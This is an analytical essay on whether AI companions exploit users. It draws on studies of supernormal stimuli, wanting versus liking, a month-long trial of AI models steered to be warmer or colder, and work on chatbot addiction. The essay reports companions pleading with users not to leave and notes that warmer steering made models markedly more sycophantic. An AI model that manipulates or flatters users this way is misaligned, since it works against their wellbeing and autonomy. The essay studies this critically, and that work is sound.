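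### Do people respond more strongly to companions than to people?

These findings show that some users become attached to AI companions. To show that companions are supernormal stimuli, researchers would also have to find that users respond more strongly to them than to other people, who are the natural cue.

The evidence on this is mixed. In another study by the same team, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member, but ChatGPT users felt less close to ChatGPT than to any of the people they rated, even strangers. De Freitas also cites the Common Sense Media survey of American teenagers, in which a minority, 31%, rated conversations with AI as at least as satisfying as those with friends. The mourning study compared the companion with products and pets, but not with people. Pets scored higher than the companion even though De Freitas attributes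 fewer of the seven features to them, so the number of features evidently doesn't predict how strongly people will become attached.

Replika's high rating for closeness might also reflect what its users lack. De Freitas notes that people are more likely to become attached to objects and other unusual figures when those close to them are unreliable. Loneliness might make a person respond more strongly to ordinary kindness, much as hunger can make a gull chick peck harder at an ordinary bill. To separate the two explanations, researchers could randomly assign similar people to a companion or to an equally available human correspondent and compare how attached they become. If people became just as attached to the human, constant availability would explain the attachment better than exaggerated warmth.

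In a trial, Kirk and colleagues varied how relationship-seeking an AI was and found that its appeal peaked at a moderate level. A warmer companion is therefore not always more attractive, but the AI could still be a supernormal stimulus, since gull chicks also preferred rods of a middling width. A moderately relationship-seeking AI would be supernormal only if it were more attentive than any friend, rather than about as warm as a good one. Testing this would require rating messages from real friends on the same scale.

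Repeated exposure is another possible test. The chicks studied by ten Cate and colleagues lost interest in the model they saw most often. If a companion's warmth were an equally empty cue, users might tire of it too. Some return for months, which suggests that they get something from it. This evidence is weak, because a companion varies its messages and people can keep wanting something that no longer gives them pleasure.

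### Would a supernormal companion be bad for its users?

Suppose AI companions are supernormal stimuli. Biologists count a response as harmful if it reduces an animal's fitness, meaning its success in surviving and reproducing, but fitness is not the same as wellbeing. A couple who use contraception respond to sexual cues without having children, which lowers their fitness but may be exactly what they want. A diabetic who puts sweetener in her tea gets the taste that once signalled energy without the sugar, and is better off. If evolution determined what a preference is for, both of these would count as failures. So even if the desire for company evolved because it helped our ancestors survive, that doesn't settle what Ben wants from company now.

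Many things people value also use exaggerated cues. Portrait painters tend to enlarge the eyes and lips, and Ross-Smith mentions the theory that some of art's appeal comes from supernormal colours and forms. Novels offer franker confessions and neater reconciliations than most friendships do. A reader who cries over a character has responded to an exaggerated cue, but may have lost nothing and gained a good deal. If exaggeration alone made a companion exploitative, most of the arts would be exploitative too.

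Grief is not a reliable sign of harm either. People feel distress at separation in attachments of every kind, including the best ones, and a widow's grief doesn't show that her marriage was bad for her. Similarly, the Replika users who expected to mourn a pet even more than their companion gave no evidence that the pet had exploited them. Nor does grief prove that a relationship was good. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s that died if its owner neglected it. Children were upset when this happened, although the toy was far simpler than any AI companion. Some Tamagotchis could instead grow up, find a partner and leave, which gave their owners a happier ending. The way a product ends can therefore affect how much people grieve, whatever they gained from it.

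Schlaepfer's conditions for a trap are more informative if we replace fitness with the user's wellbeing. For most of human history, only people could hold a sympathetic conversation, so sympathetic words were fairly good evidence that someone was paying attention and might help. Language models have weakened that connection within a few years. The first two conditions therefore seem plausible for AI companions in general. The third, that a better option is available, depends on the user. The person who woke at night, unable to tell asthma from anxiety, had no friend or therapist to call at that hour. Ben has friends, but he sees less of them than he used to.

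Knox and colleagues say a companion harms someone if it leaves them worse off overall than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. Failing to benefit someone does not count as harm. Because of the comparison with a better design, a companion might be better for a user than an evening alone and still harm them, if the same company could have offered a version that comforted them and then let them go to bed.

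### What a companion's warmth signals

The useful criterion that remains after these objections is whether responding to the cue still brings what the cue signals. It does not depend on how strong the response is, whether the cue is natural or how much the person would grieve. We do have to say what the cue signals to this particular person, because a calorie-free sweetener fails someone who needs energy but suits someone who only wants the taste. That can be hard to determine, as with the chicks that may have taken the rod for a worm.

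A friend's warmth can signal several things at once. If she replies kindly and to the point, she has probably listened. An AI companion's reply also depends on what the user wrote, and can pick up details and put a vague worry into words. A user who wants that help can get it whether or not the AI feels sympathy.

A friend's warmth is also evidence of what she will do later. She may visit you in hospital, lend you money or tell you that you are about to make a mistake. An AI companion can warn you about a mistake if its designers allow it, but it can't sit by your hospital bed. It will be available only as long as the company keeps it running and doesn't change it too much, as Replika's users discovered. Someone who responds to its warmth by letting a friendship lapse may be counting on help they won't get.

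A friend's warmth is also evidence that you matter to her, because her time is limited and she could have spent the evening with someone else. An AI companion can be equally warm to millions of people at once, and its developers trained it to produce replies that people approve of, so its warmth is very weak evidence that it values any particular user. Knox and colleagues define a companion's care by how it appears to the human, and take no position on whether the AI gains or feels anything. That is enough to define companionship, but a user who wants somebody to care whether he sleeps wants more than the appearance of care.

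A companion can satisfy a preference and then exploit one in the same conversation. Ben may want to talk over his day and calm down, and for the first twenty minutes the companion helps him do that. When he says goodnight, it pleads with him to stay, which signals that someone will be hurt if he leaves. He stays another forty minutes, but this spares no one any pain unless the companion can be hurt.

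## Wanting a companion more while liking it less

When Ben stays for another forty minutes, he may not be enjoying them. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the pull to seek or continue it. Experiments have shown that wanting can rise or persist while liking falls, which suggests another way to recognise an exploited preference. Before these experiments, in the 1980s, roughly speaking, most neuroscientists thought that people want things in proportion to the pleasure they get from them. A user whose liking has fallen might still open the app every night and get little out of it, and their log would look the same as an enthusiast's.

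### Rats that liked sugar but didn't want it

The standard view in the 1980s was that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produces the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall that they believed this too. To test it, they needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on how hard an animal works for a reward, so they used facial expressions. Babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, and rats do much the same. An experimenter can run sugar solution straight into a rat's mouth and watch its face, so the rat doesn't have to do anything to get the sugar.

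In one experiment, a toxin removed 98–99% of the dopamine from two regions of rats' brains that are central to reward. The rats no longer wanted rewards, so they didn't eat, drink or pursue anything else of their own accord. But they still liked sugar. When it was put in their mouths, they licked their lips as other rats do, which they shouldn't have done if dopamine produced pleasure. After training that turned them against the taste, they gaped at it instead, so their expressions weren't just a fixed reflex to sweetness.

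Other experiments produced wanting without liking. When researchers stimulated rats' dopamine systems, the animals pursued and ate more food but showed no more pleasure in it. In an extreme case, researchers stimulated the amygdala, which activates the same circuits, while rats encountered a rod that gave mildly painful shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two touches, but these rats touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to get back to it.

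There is similar evidence from people. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings even when they are apathetic about getting them. Up to 45% of patients who take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble or shop. In another study, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

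### Why the split might be a warning

Robinson and Berridge built these findings into a theory of addiction in 1993. Repeated, intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system of susceptible people more reactive, a change called sensitisation that can last for years. Because this system produces wanting and not liking, sensitisation makes people want the drug more without making the drug more pleasant. The wanting comes in bursts, mostly when something reminds the person of the drug in a setting where they could take it. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette during a long flight, but start to as landing approaches.

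Wanting something is usually fair evidence that it benefits a person, because people learn to want what has pleased them, and much of what pleases them does them good. Sensitisation can make a person want a drug more without the drug pleasing them more, so the increase in wanting isn't evidence that the drug is better than they thought. If something similar happens with AI companions, using a companion could make someone want it more, even if its replies never change.

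*The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* contrasts ordinary desire, which has a goal that a person can state, with an urge that depends more on cues. The theory concerns the second kind of wanting. Someone who does tedious exercises for a bad knee wants to do them in the ordinary sense and may enjoy them less each week, but isn't being exploited. So a gap between wanting and liking is a warning sign only if the wanting is cue-driven, or at least has no good reason behind it.

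Liking doesn't have to fall either. Robinson and Berridge cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed an alcohol disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it "remained high and stable". They say a figure in their original paper, which showed liking in decline, helped create the misunderstanding that it must fall. A test based only on falling pleasure would therefore miss many of the people the theory describes.

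They proposed the theory for drugs, but they now think that some people become sensitised without any. Their evidence comes from brain-imaging studies of gambling, binge eating and compulsive sex, in which cues for the activity set off unusually strong responses in the same circuits. Whether conversation can do this is an open question. They also found that a cue that brings food half the time attracts rats more than one that always brings it. This suggests that a companion that is kind every time might have less pull than a slot machine, although the user still can't predict exactly what it will write.

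### A month with warmer and colder models

Kirk and colleagues looked for decoupling in the trial already mentioned, which they ran in the spring of 2025. They needed to vary how relationship-seeking an AI was while changing as little else as possible. A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, which it updates layer by layer before it picks the next word. The researchers trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers v, and added it to the model's own list h at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model:

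h′ = h + λv

Here λ is the dose. To find v, they used nearly 16,000 examples, each with a relationship-seeking and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. They adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding reply more likely.

Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a model to abandon them. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

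The trial used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. We can call models with positive doses warm and those with negative doses cold. According to the revised paper, the trial had 2,028 UK adults, two more than in the first version, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation. Participants talked to their model for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomised which of the five models each person got, whether they discussed emotional and personal topics or debated UK policy, and whether the model received summaries of their earlier conversations or started afresh each day. In a separate study, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

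Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Across a slightly wider range of doses, from −1.5 to 1.5, its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89%. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of friendliness from the effect of agreement.

### What warmth did to liking and wanting

The table gives the difference between the warm and cold models on each measure, in points on a scale from 0 to 100. The last three rows come from the end of the trial, and the others are averages over the month.

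| Measure | When people answered | Warm minus cold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engaging | After each conversation | +7.4 |
| Likeable | After each conversation | +5.4 |
| Helpful | After each conversation | +0.2 |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | Weekly | +6.0 |
| Feels understood by the AI and connected to it | Weekly | +10.3 |
| Relies on the AI | Weekly | +2.7 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | Weekly | +2.5 |
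| More like a friend than a tool | Weekly | +14.5 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | At the end | +5.8 |
| AI seems conscious | At the end | +11.0 |
| AI is conscious | At the end | +4.9 |

All of these differences except the one for helpfulness are statistically significant. People enjoyed the warm models more but didn't find them more useful.

People enjoyed the warm models less as the month went on. In the first conversation, they rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, and by the twentieth the warm models were still ahead, but by only 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19 points a session, or nearly 4 points. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people finding the cold models more engaging.

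Developers who train models on people's reactions to short exchanges collect those reactions when warmth has its greatest advantage. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such ratings overestimate how much people will later approve of a relationship-seeking AI. This is among the trial's best-supported results because it is based on a comparison of randomly assigned groups and more than 37,000 sets of ratings.

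Sadness, by contrast, rose by 1.9 points a week across all the models, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. Sadness, engagingness, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at a dose of 0.5. The median model released in 2025 scored the equivalent of 0.28 on the same scale, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the dose with the largest effects.

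Emotional topics had a similar pattern to warmth. They made the first conversation 2.6 points more engaging than a policy debate, but they had no clear advantage over the month, and people rated them 4.3 points less helpful. People who discussed emotional topics nevertheless scored 8.6 points higher on reliance on the AI, a gap that grew from week to week, and were 7.5 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship. Memory had no effect on how much people liked the AI, although it made the AI seem a little more like a friend and more conscious.

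At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time without extra pay, and 44% chose it. They had reported much more sadness than those who didn't (66 points against 36). But warm models didn't produce significantly more goodbyes than cold ones overall, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model. Nearly 16% of those people felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% of those who said goodbye to the other models.

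### Mood, health and beliefs about AI

People felt 2.5 points more positive after a conversation with a warm model than after one with a cold model, but this benefit also shrank over the month. The researchers measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after, and combined them into scores for emotional and social health. Warmth made no detectable difference to either score. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average effect at this amount of use.

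People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no better or worse off than people who had a single session, while the policy group had improved a little. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations may have taken the place of something more useful without doing direct harm.

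The trial also changed what people believed about AI. Most participants still thought AI isn't conscious, but those who had spent a month with a warm model were less sure of it, and more likely to think AI can feel pleased or hurt. A single session had no such effect a month later. Someone who comes to believe a companion can be hurt has a new reason to stay when it pleads with them, whether or not the belief is true.

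### The people who wanted it more and liked it less

Averages can't show whether the same people both liked the AI less and wanted it more, so the researchers estimated each participant's trend in liking from daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and their trend in wanting from weekly ratings of sadness. They then sorted people by whether each trend went up or down. The last column below gives the shares expected if the two trends were unrelated, calculated from the totals.

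| Profile | Liking | Wanting | Share found | Share if unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned engagement | Up | Up | 45.2% | 40% |
| Aligned disengagement | Down | Down | 18.1% | 13% |
| Healthy satiation | Up | Down | 13.8% | 19% |
| Decoupled dependency | Down | Up | 23.0% | 28% |

In this trial, 23% of participants had the profile that the researchers associate with dependency, fewer than the 28% we would expect if liking and wanting were unrelated. Sadness, the measure of wanting, increased for 77% of the people whose liking rose and for 56% of those whose liking fell. Wanting and liking mostly moved together, so the 23% is not by itself evidence that anything had made them diverge.

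Some people also landed in each profile by chance. Suppose someone's sadness has no trend but varies from week to week, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A trend fitted to n equally spaced ratings then has a standard error of

10 / √(n(n² − 1)/12)

With four weekly ratings, this is about 4.5 points a week, more than twice the average rise. A person's mood on two Fridays could easily determine their profile. The statistical model pulls each person's trend towards the average to make the estimates steadier. But because average sadness rose, someone whose own ratings stayed flat is likely to count as wanting the AI more. The researchers also ran checks that accounted for the size of the trends.

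Comparing the randomised groups is more informative, because this kind of noise affects all of them. The researchers report the number needed to harm, which is how many people must receive one treatment instead of another for one more person to show the bad outcome, calculated as 1 divided by the difference in risk. It was 23 for warm models compared with cold ones, and also for emotional topics compared with policy, a difference of about 4 percentage points in each case. For warm models discussing emotional topics compared with cold models discussing policy, it was 11, a difference of about 9 points.

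These differences are real, but the reported odds imply that roughly 25% of people with a warm model had the dependency profile, against 21% of those with a cold one. Most people with the profile would therefore probably have had it even if their AI had been formal and distant. The profile also covers people who still like their AI, such as someone who enjoys every conversation but whose rating slipped from 80 to 77.

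### Is sadness the same as wanting?

The inference to dependency assumes that sadness is a measure of wanting. Each Friday, participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This measures separation distress, which Robinson and Berridge would distinguish from wanting in their sense, a pull triggered by cues. They developed their theory partly against the older view that addicts take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal distress. In that view, each pleasure sets off an unpleasant reaction that grows with repetition. Sadness that builds up over four weeks fits the older view at least as well as theirs.

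The rise in sadness is also hard to interpret because most of it came in the final week, when "finished this week" meant that the conversations were over for good, not just until Monday. Participants may have been sadder because the conversations were ending, without having become more drawn to them. To test this, researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that they will keep their access, and see whether their sadness rises as well.

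The trial gave people little opportunity to show cue-driven wanting. The researchers scheduled the sessions and paid participants for their time, so people could turn up without feeling any urge to. A better test would let people open the app whenever they liked, send some of them notifications at random, and record how often they responded. The trial's measure of reliance included a wish to talk to the AI between sessions, which is closer to cue-driven wanting, but warmth raised reliance by less than 3 points. The intention to seek companionship rose by twice as much, but that may only mean that people found the conversations worthwhile and planned to have more.

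Separation distress alone does not establish attachment, which in the strict sense requires all four of its markers. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. They found that the studies did not establish either attachment in this strict sense or behavioural addiction, which has separate clinical criteria.

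Comparisons between the month-long trial and the single-session study are weaker still, because people weren't randomly assigned to one or the other. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session, which implies that about 28% of people said goodbye after one session. Repetition may have caused the difference, but people who sign up for a month of conversations may also differ from those who sign up for a single session, even when both come from the same pool of volunteers. The same caution applies to the finding that policy debates improved people's emotional health.

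Kirk and colleagues call their findings "early signals" and suggest that companions may do harm mainly by displacing better activities, rather than through the severe loss of control seen in addiction. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) goes further, describing "addiction-like patterns" in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. It summarizes a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, where several members of Kirk's team work. The trial supports the narrower claim that warmth made people sadder to stop and more inclined to seek companionship, while the extra enjoyment it gave them shrank.

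### Fading novelty in good relationships

Even if sadness measured wanting perfectly, the pattern might be harmless. After a few years, friends are less exciting than they were at first but much harder to lose, and people don't usually think this means the friendship has become exploitative.

Kirk and colleagues anticipate this objection. They reply that in a healthy relationship, excitement gives way to something deeper, so people should feel better understood over time. But their participants' ratings of how understood they felt fell by 1.7 points a week across all the models, and a little faster with the warmer ones.

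The reply rightly looks for the benefit that a growing attachment is supposed to bring, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. People who talked to warm models still felt considerably better understood, on average, than people who talked to cold ones. Half the participants talked to a model that, unlike a friend, kept no memory from one day to the next, although memory made little difference to most of the results. Four weeks of ten-minute conversations on assigned topics is also a short trial for any friendship, and many human acquaintances might do no better under the same rules.

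The reply also assumes that the purpose of the conversations was to be understood. A user who wants to calm down or think aloud about a decision can do that with an AI that understands her no better in December than in November. For her, helpfulness would be the more relevant rating. Helpfulness ratings held steady across the trial overall but declined in the emotional conversations, which are closest to what people use companions for.

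### Measuring Ana and Ben over time

Ana and Ben have identical logs and give identical ratings, but repeated questions might tell them apart. Suppose each answers three short questions every night for six months. Before opening the app, they say how strongly they feel drawn to it and how much they expect to enjoy it, and afterwards they say how much they enjoyed it. Six months of answers also makes the trends far more reliable. With 26 weekly averages instead of four ratings, and the same 10-point variation, the standard error of each trend falls from 4.5 points a week to about 0.26.

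The question about expected enjoyment separates two problems that look alike from outside. If Ben keeps expecting a lovely evening and having a dull one, he is forecasting badly, and showing him his own ratings might be enough to change what he does. If he expects a dull evening and still feels drawn to the app, his desire to use it doesn't depend on how much he expects to enjoy it, which is much closer to what Robinson and Berridge mean by wanting.

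Ben should also rate different parts of the session separately. He might give the first twenty minutes 8 out of 10 and the next forty 3, which averages 4.7 over the hour. If he used to leave after twenty minutes, his average would have fallen from 8 to 4.7 even though he likes the part he came for as much as before. A single rating at the end would make it seem that he likes the companion less, when the problem is that he can't stop after twenty minutes.

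A break from the app could help distinguish missing the companion from a lasting, cue-driven urge to use it. With drugs, withdrawal distress usually fades within days or weeks, while sensitised wanting lasts for months or years and returns when the person encounters a reminder. If Ben is sad for a week and then stops thinking about the companion, he probably missed it in an ordinary way. If he still goes back when he gets a notification two months later, even though he doesn't expect to enjoy the conversations, that would be better evidence of cue-driven wanting than anything in the trial.

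Ana might fail a crude version of this test. As she moves on to harder conversations, she may enjoy the rehearsals less but want them more because they work. She would then fit the dependency profile. It would help to know when she feels drawn to the app. If it is mostly before a difficult conversation, and she loses interest afterward, her wanting follows her reasons for using it.

Ben might pass this test. His ratings could stay high for the full hour while his wanting stays level, and he would still have twenty fewer hours a month for his friends. Measuring his wanting and liking would then give no reason to call his preference exploited. Any such reason would have to come from what he gives up for the extra time, or from how the companion gets him to stay.

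## Heavy use, habit and addiction

People say they are addicted to almost anything they do a lot, from crosswords to running, and some research on chatbots uses the word nearly as loosely. A friend who knew how Ben spends his evenings might say he was addicted too. If the friend were right, Ben might need help to stop, but the friend might only mean that he does it a lot.

A behavioural addiction is an addiction to an activity, such as gambling, rather than to a drug. The person has lost control of the activity and keeps doing it even though it is seriously damaging their life. High engagement also takes up a lot of time and thought, but the person can still stop. A habit is an action that a familiar situation triggers with little thought, such as opening an app when getting into bed. Attachment to a person or an AI companion need not involve loss of control.

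An hour of use a night could come from any of these. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that people with similar amounts of use can be enjoying it casually, seeking extra reassurance or relying on it as a central way to manage their emotions. Petrova (2025), in *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots*, reports a study in which users' bonds with chatbots rested more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection.

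### Why a devoted hobbyist can look like an addict

Much of the research uses criteria from the psychologist Mark Griffiths. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, list his six components:

- *Salience*: the activity dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour.
- *Mood modification*: the person uses it to change how they feel.
- *Tolerance*: they need more of it to get the same effect.
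- *Withdrawal*: they feel bad when they can't do it.
- *Conflict*: it interferes with the rest of their life.
- *Relapse*: they try to cut down and fail.

Researchers have no agreed definition of chatbot addiction, so gaming is the nearest model. DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, lists nine symptoms of internet gaming disorder, and a diagnosis requires at least five within a year. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's manual, defines gaming disorder by three core features: impaired control over gaming, giving it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continuing despite negative consequences.

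Suppose a woman spends thirty hours a week restoring a wooden boat. She thinks about it at work, gets irritable when rain keeps her away, wants longer and longer weekends on it, has given up tennis, and goes to the boatyard to forget her troubles at the office. If we apply DSM-5's nine gaming symptoms to boats, she has five: preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, loss of other interests and escapism. Yet she could stop if she needed to, and her job and marriage are fine. DSM-5 also requires significant impairment or distress, but a questionnaire that only counts symptoms would label her an addict. She has at most one of the three features in ICD-11, the increasing priority given to the activity.

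In *Distinguishing addiction and high engagement in the context of online game playing*, Charlton and Danforth (2007) examined this problem by surveying players of the game Asheron's Call and looking at which answers went together. Conflict, withdrawal, relapse and behavioural salience (the game dominating what a person does) formed one group, which they treated as the core criteria for addiction. They treated thinking about the game a lot, needing more of it and getting a buzz from it as peripheral, because highly engaged players who weren't addicted experienced these too. If we require all the core criteria, the boat restorer no longer counts as an addict, because she has neither conflict nor relapse.

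### Would a loving partner count as addicted?

Addiction is harder to recognise with an AI companion than with a boat, because several signs of addiction are also signs of love. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) analysed posts by teenagers who used Character.AI. It found all six components of addiction in the 318 posts, according to Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*. The table compares the researchers' descriptions with someone in a happy relationship with another person.

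| Component | In the teenagers' posts | Would a loving partner meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salience | Growing emotional attachment to bots in place of people | Yes, apart from "in place of people" |
| Mood modification | Turning to a bot when stressed or lonely | Yes |
| Withdrawal | Feeling sad, anxious or incomplete without it | Yes, when apart |
| Tolerance | Needing more use to feel satisfied or grounded | Often, in the early months |
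| Relapse | Trying to stop, then returning days or weeks later | Only after trying to leave |
| Conflict | Wanting to continue while feeling bad about overuse | Not usually |

Attachment overlaps with the addiction criteria because it includes turning to someone for comfort and being upset when they go, which are close to mood modification and withdrawal. Charlton and Danforth treat withdrawal as a core criterion, which may therefore suit games better than companions. Relapse and conflict are better signs of a problem, though couples do break up and reunite, and people newly in love neglect their friends. Someone who keeps going back to a partner who mistreats them would also meet both criteria, and that relationship is a real problem.

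Some research on companions focuses on the signs that love and addiction share. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users for *How AI Companionship Develops* and listed five psychological impacts: relationship intensity, attachment, salience, tolerance and withdrawal. A devoted husband could score high on all five, and the list leaves out conflict and relapse. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes one study that defines addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment together with difficulty stopping, and only the second of these is about control.

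This makes some results hard to interpret. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal. The companions people like best may be the most addictive, or the questions about dependence may have partly measured how much people liked the companion.

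### Evidence from people who say they are addicted

Shen and colleagues searched 14 Reddit forums and found 334 posts and comments in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots. They distinguished three types. In escapist roleplay (125 entries), people became absorbed in fictional worlds and characters. In pseudosocial companionship (86), they formed a strong emotional bond with a chatbot as a friend, lover or therapist. In the epistemic rabbit hole (13), they compulsively searched for information. The researchers couldn't assign a type to the rest.

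Some of these people were clearly in trouble. One kept deleting and reinstalling the app, felt stress and chest pain when doing anything else, and got relief only from talking to the AI. Another spent whole days on stories and characters and neglected schoolwork. Shen and colleagues attribute the attraction to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with very little effort.

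However, only 197 of the 334 entries mentioned any symptom. Salience appeared in 109 and relapse in 45. Conflict, where the activity interferes with the rest of the person's life, appeared in 63, or fewer than one in five. That may understate the problem, since people writing on a forum don't set out to list every symptom. The study's table of symptoms does not include tolerance, although the study of the 318 teenage posts did report it.

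The study's support for Griffiths's model is weaker than it looks, because the researchers searched for posts that fitted existing definitions of behavioural addiction and used his components to guide their coding. They also list "free therapist" among the reasons people become addicted. Their example is a user who said a "comfort bot" had helped them work through trauma and seek medical help, so that user seems to have got much of what they wanted.

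*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) is a much larger study of teenagers by some of the same researchers as the earlier one. It began with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and ended with 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. A language model judged which posts were likely to come from someone aged 13 to 17. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those it labelled as teenage fitted that description, but it missed about a quarter of the posts that did.

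The posts describe comfort, self-discovery and practice for human relationships, as well as emotional dependence and disruption to school and social life. Some people felt guilt, obligation or grief even though they knew the AI was artificial. We can't infer from the posts how common any of this is, because the search gave extra points to posts that combined attachment with social impairment, or overuse with recovery, and the researchers told the language model to prioritize quotations about dependence and difficulty stopping.

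Surveys can reach people who don't post about their problems, but most collect all their data at a single point in time. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, includes a survey of 496 adults in China that linked dependence on Replika to difficulty communicating with people. Dependence might have caused the difficulty, or people who already struggled to communicate might have come to depend on Replika. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating heavy chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, because clinicians have begun to see vulnerable people become unwell after intensive use. Their article is a viewpoint and does not test the proposal.

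### The case against the diagnosis

In *Are we overpathologizing everyday life?*, Billieux and colleagues (2015) warned that researchers choose a popular activity, turn the criteria for drug addiction into a questionnaire about it, and then identify people who score highly. This method could find an addiction to almost anything, including restoring boats. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues (2025) made the same criticism of chatbot research in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, arguing that studies of "ChatGPT addiction" had not shown that users suffered serious consequences or impairment.

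*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* gives them some support. It reports that researchers have either adapted scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction, or written new ones. The new scales may confuse emotional dependence with practical reliance on a tool, or measure a strong bond rather than dependence. A programmer who can't work comfortably without ChatGPT might get a similar score to a man who can't sleep without saying goodnight to his companion.

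Shen and colleagues present their accounts partly as a reply to these critics. The accounts make it hard to deny that some people are suffering serious consequences, but they don't show how many people are affected or whether the chatbot is the cause. In 22 of the roleplay entries, users mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life. One user said they had struggled with it long before downloading Character.AI, and that the app made it far more intense.

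Stricter definitions can exclude too much. *How can we conceptualize behavioural addiction without pathologizing common behaviours?* (Kardefelt-Winther, Billieux and colleagues, 2017) requires a persistent activity that causes significant harm or distress and impairs the person's life. It excludes cases that another disorder explains better, or where the activity is a way of coping. Many people use companions to cope with loneliness or stress. If one of them stops sleeping and loses her job because of her companion use, coping is a poor reason to say that the use isn't a problem, though it is a reason to treat her loneliness as well.

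Impram, Szabo and their colleagues are similarly cautious. Their review of 12 studies did not find that behavioural addiction had been established. Dolan reports that they concluded people's involvement with social AI varies widely and doesn't follow a single path from warm feelings to a disorder. The researchers distinguish relying on a chatbot for reassurance from losing control of its use, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm. Their review is a limited test of whether companion addiction exists, because it stops at 2025, some of the studies concern robots or older scripted chatbots, and the records of the original search no longer exist. They rechecked every source but don't claim that the set is complete.

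### Replika against word games

A randomised trial can avoid some of these problems. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, recruited 183 adults and assigned each to chat with Replika or play *New York Times* word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. They paid the participants, offered bonuses for regular use and checked daily screenshots. The 155 people who finished did their task an average of 6.6 days a week.

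The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in how much they thought the task had affected their relationships, or in social health, a measure that covers satisfaction with friendships, a sense of belonging and support in a crisis. Participants with more signs of psychological vulnerability, such as low self-esteem and mental health conditions, reported no greater effects than the others. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed small benefits or harms.

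Replika's users reported a stronger desire for company after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two (1.94 against 1.49), but not after three. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people. The questions covered only whether participants wanted company, support or someone to talk to, so some may have wanted more time with Replika.

People who began with a stronger desire for company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who did reported more benefit to their relationships with family and friends. But they didn't score higher on social health. Either the benefit was mostly perceived or the scale was too crude to detect it. The trial didn't randomise how humanlike Replika seemed, so it can't show that this perception caused the reported benefits.

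Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had continued without being paid. Sixty-five people in each group replied. In the word-game group, 40 (62%) had kept playing after the trial and 26 still were. In the Replika group, 14 (22%) had kept using it and six still were. The games were more habit-forming, which is some evidence against the idea that most people who try companions get hooked.

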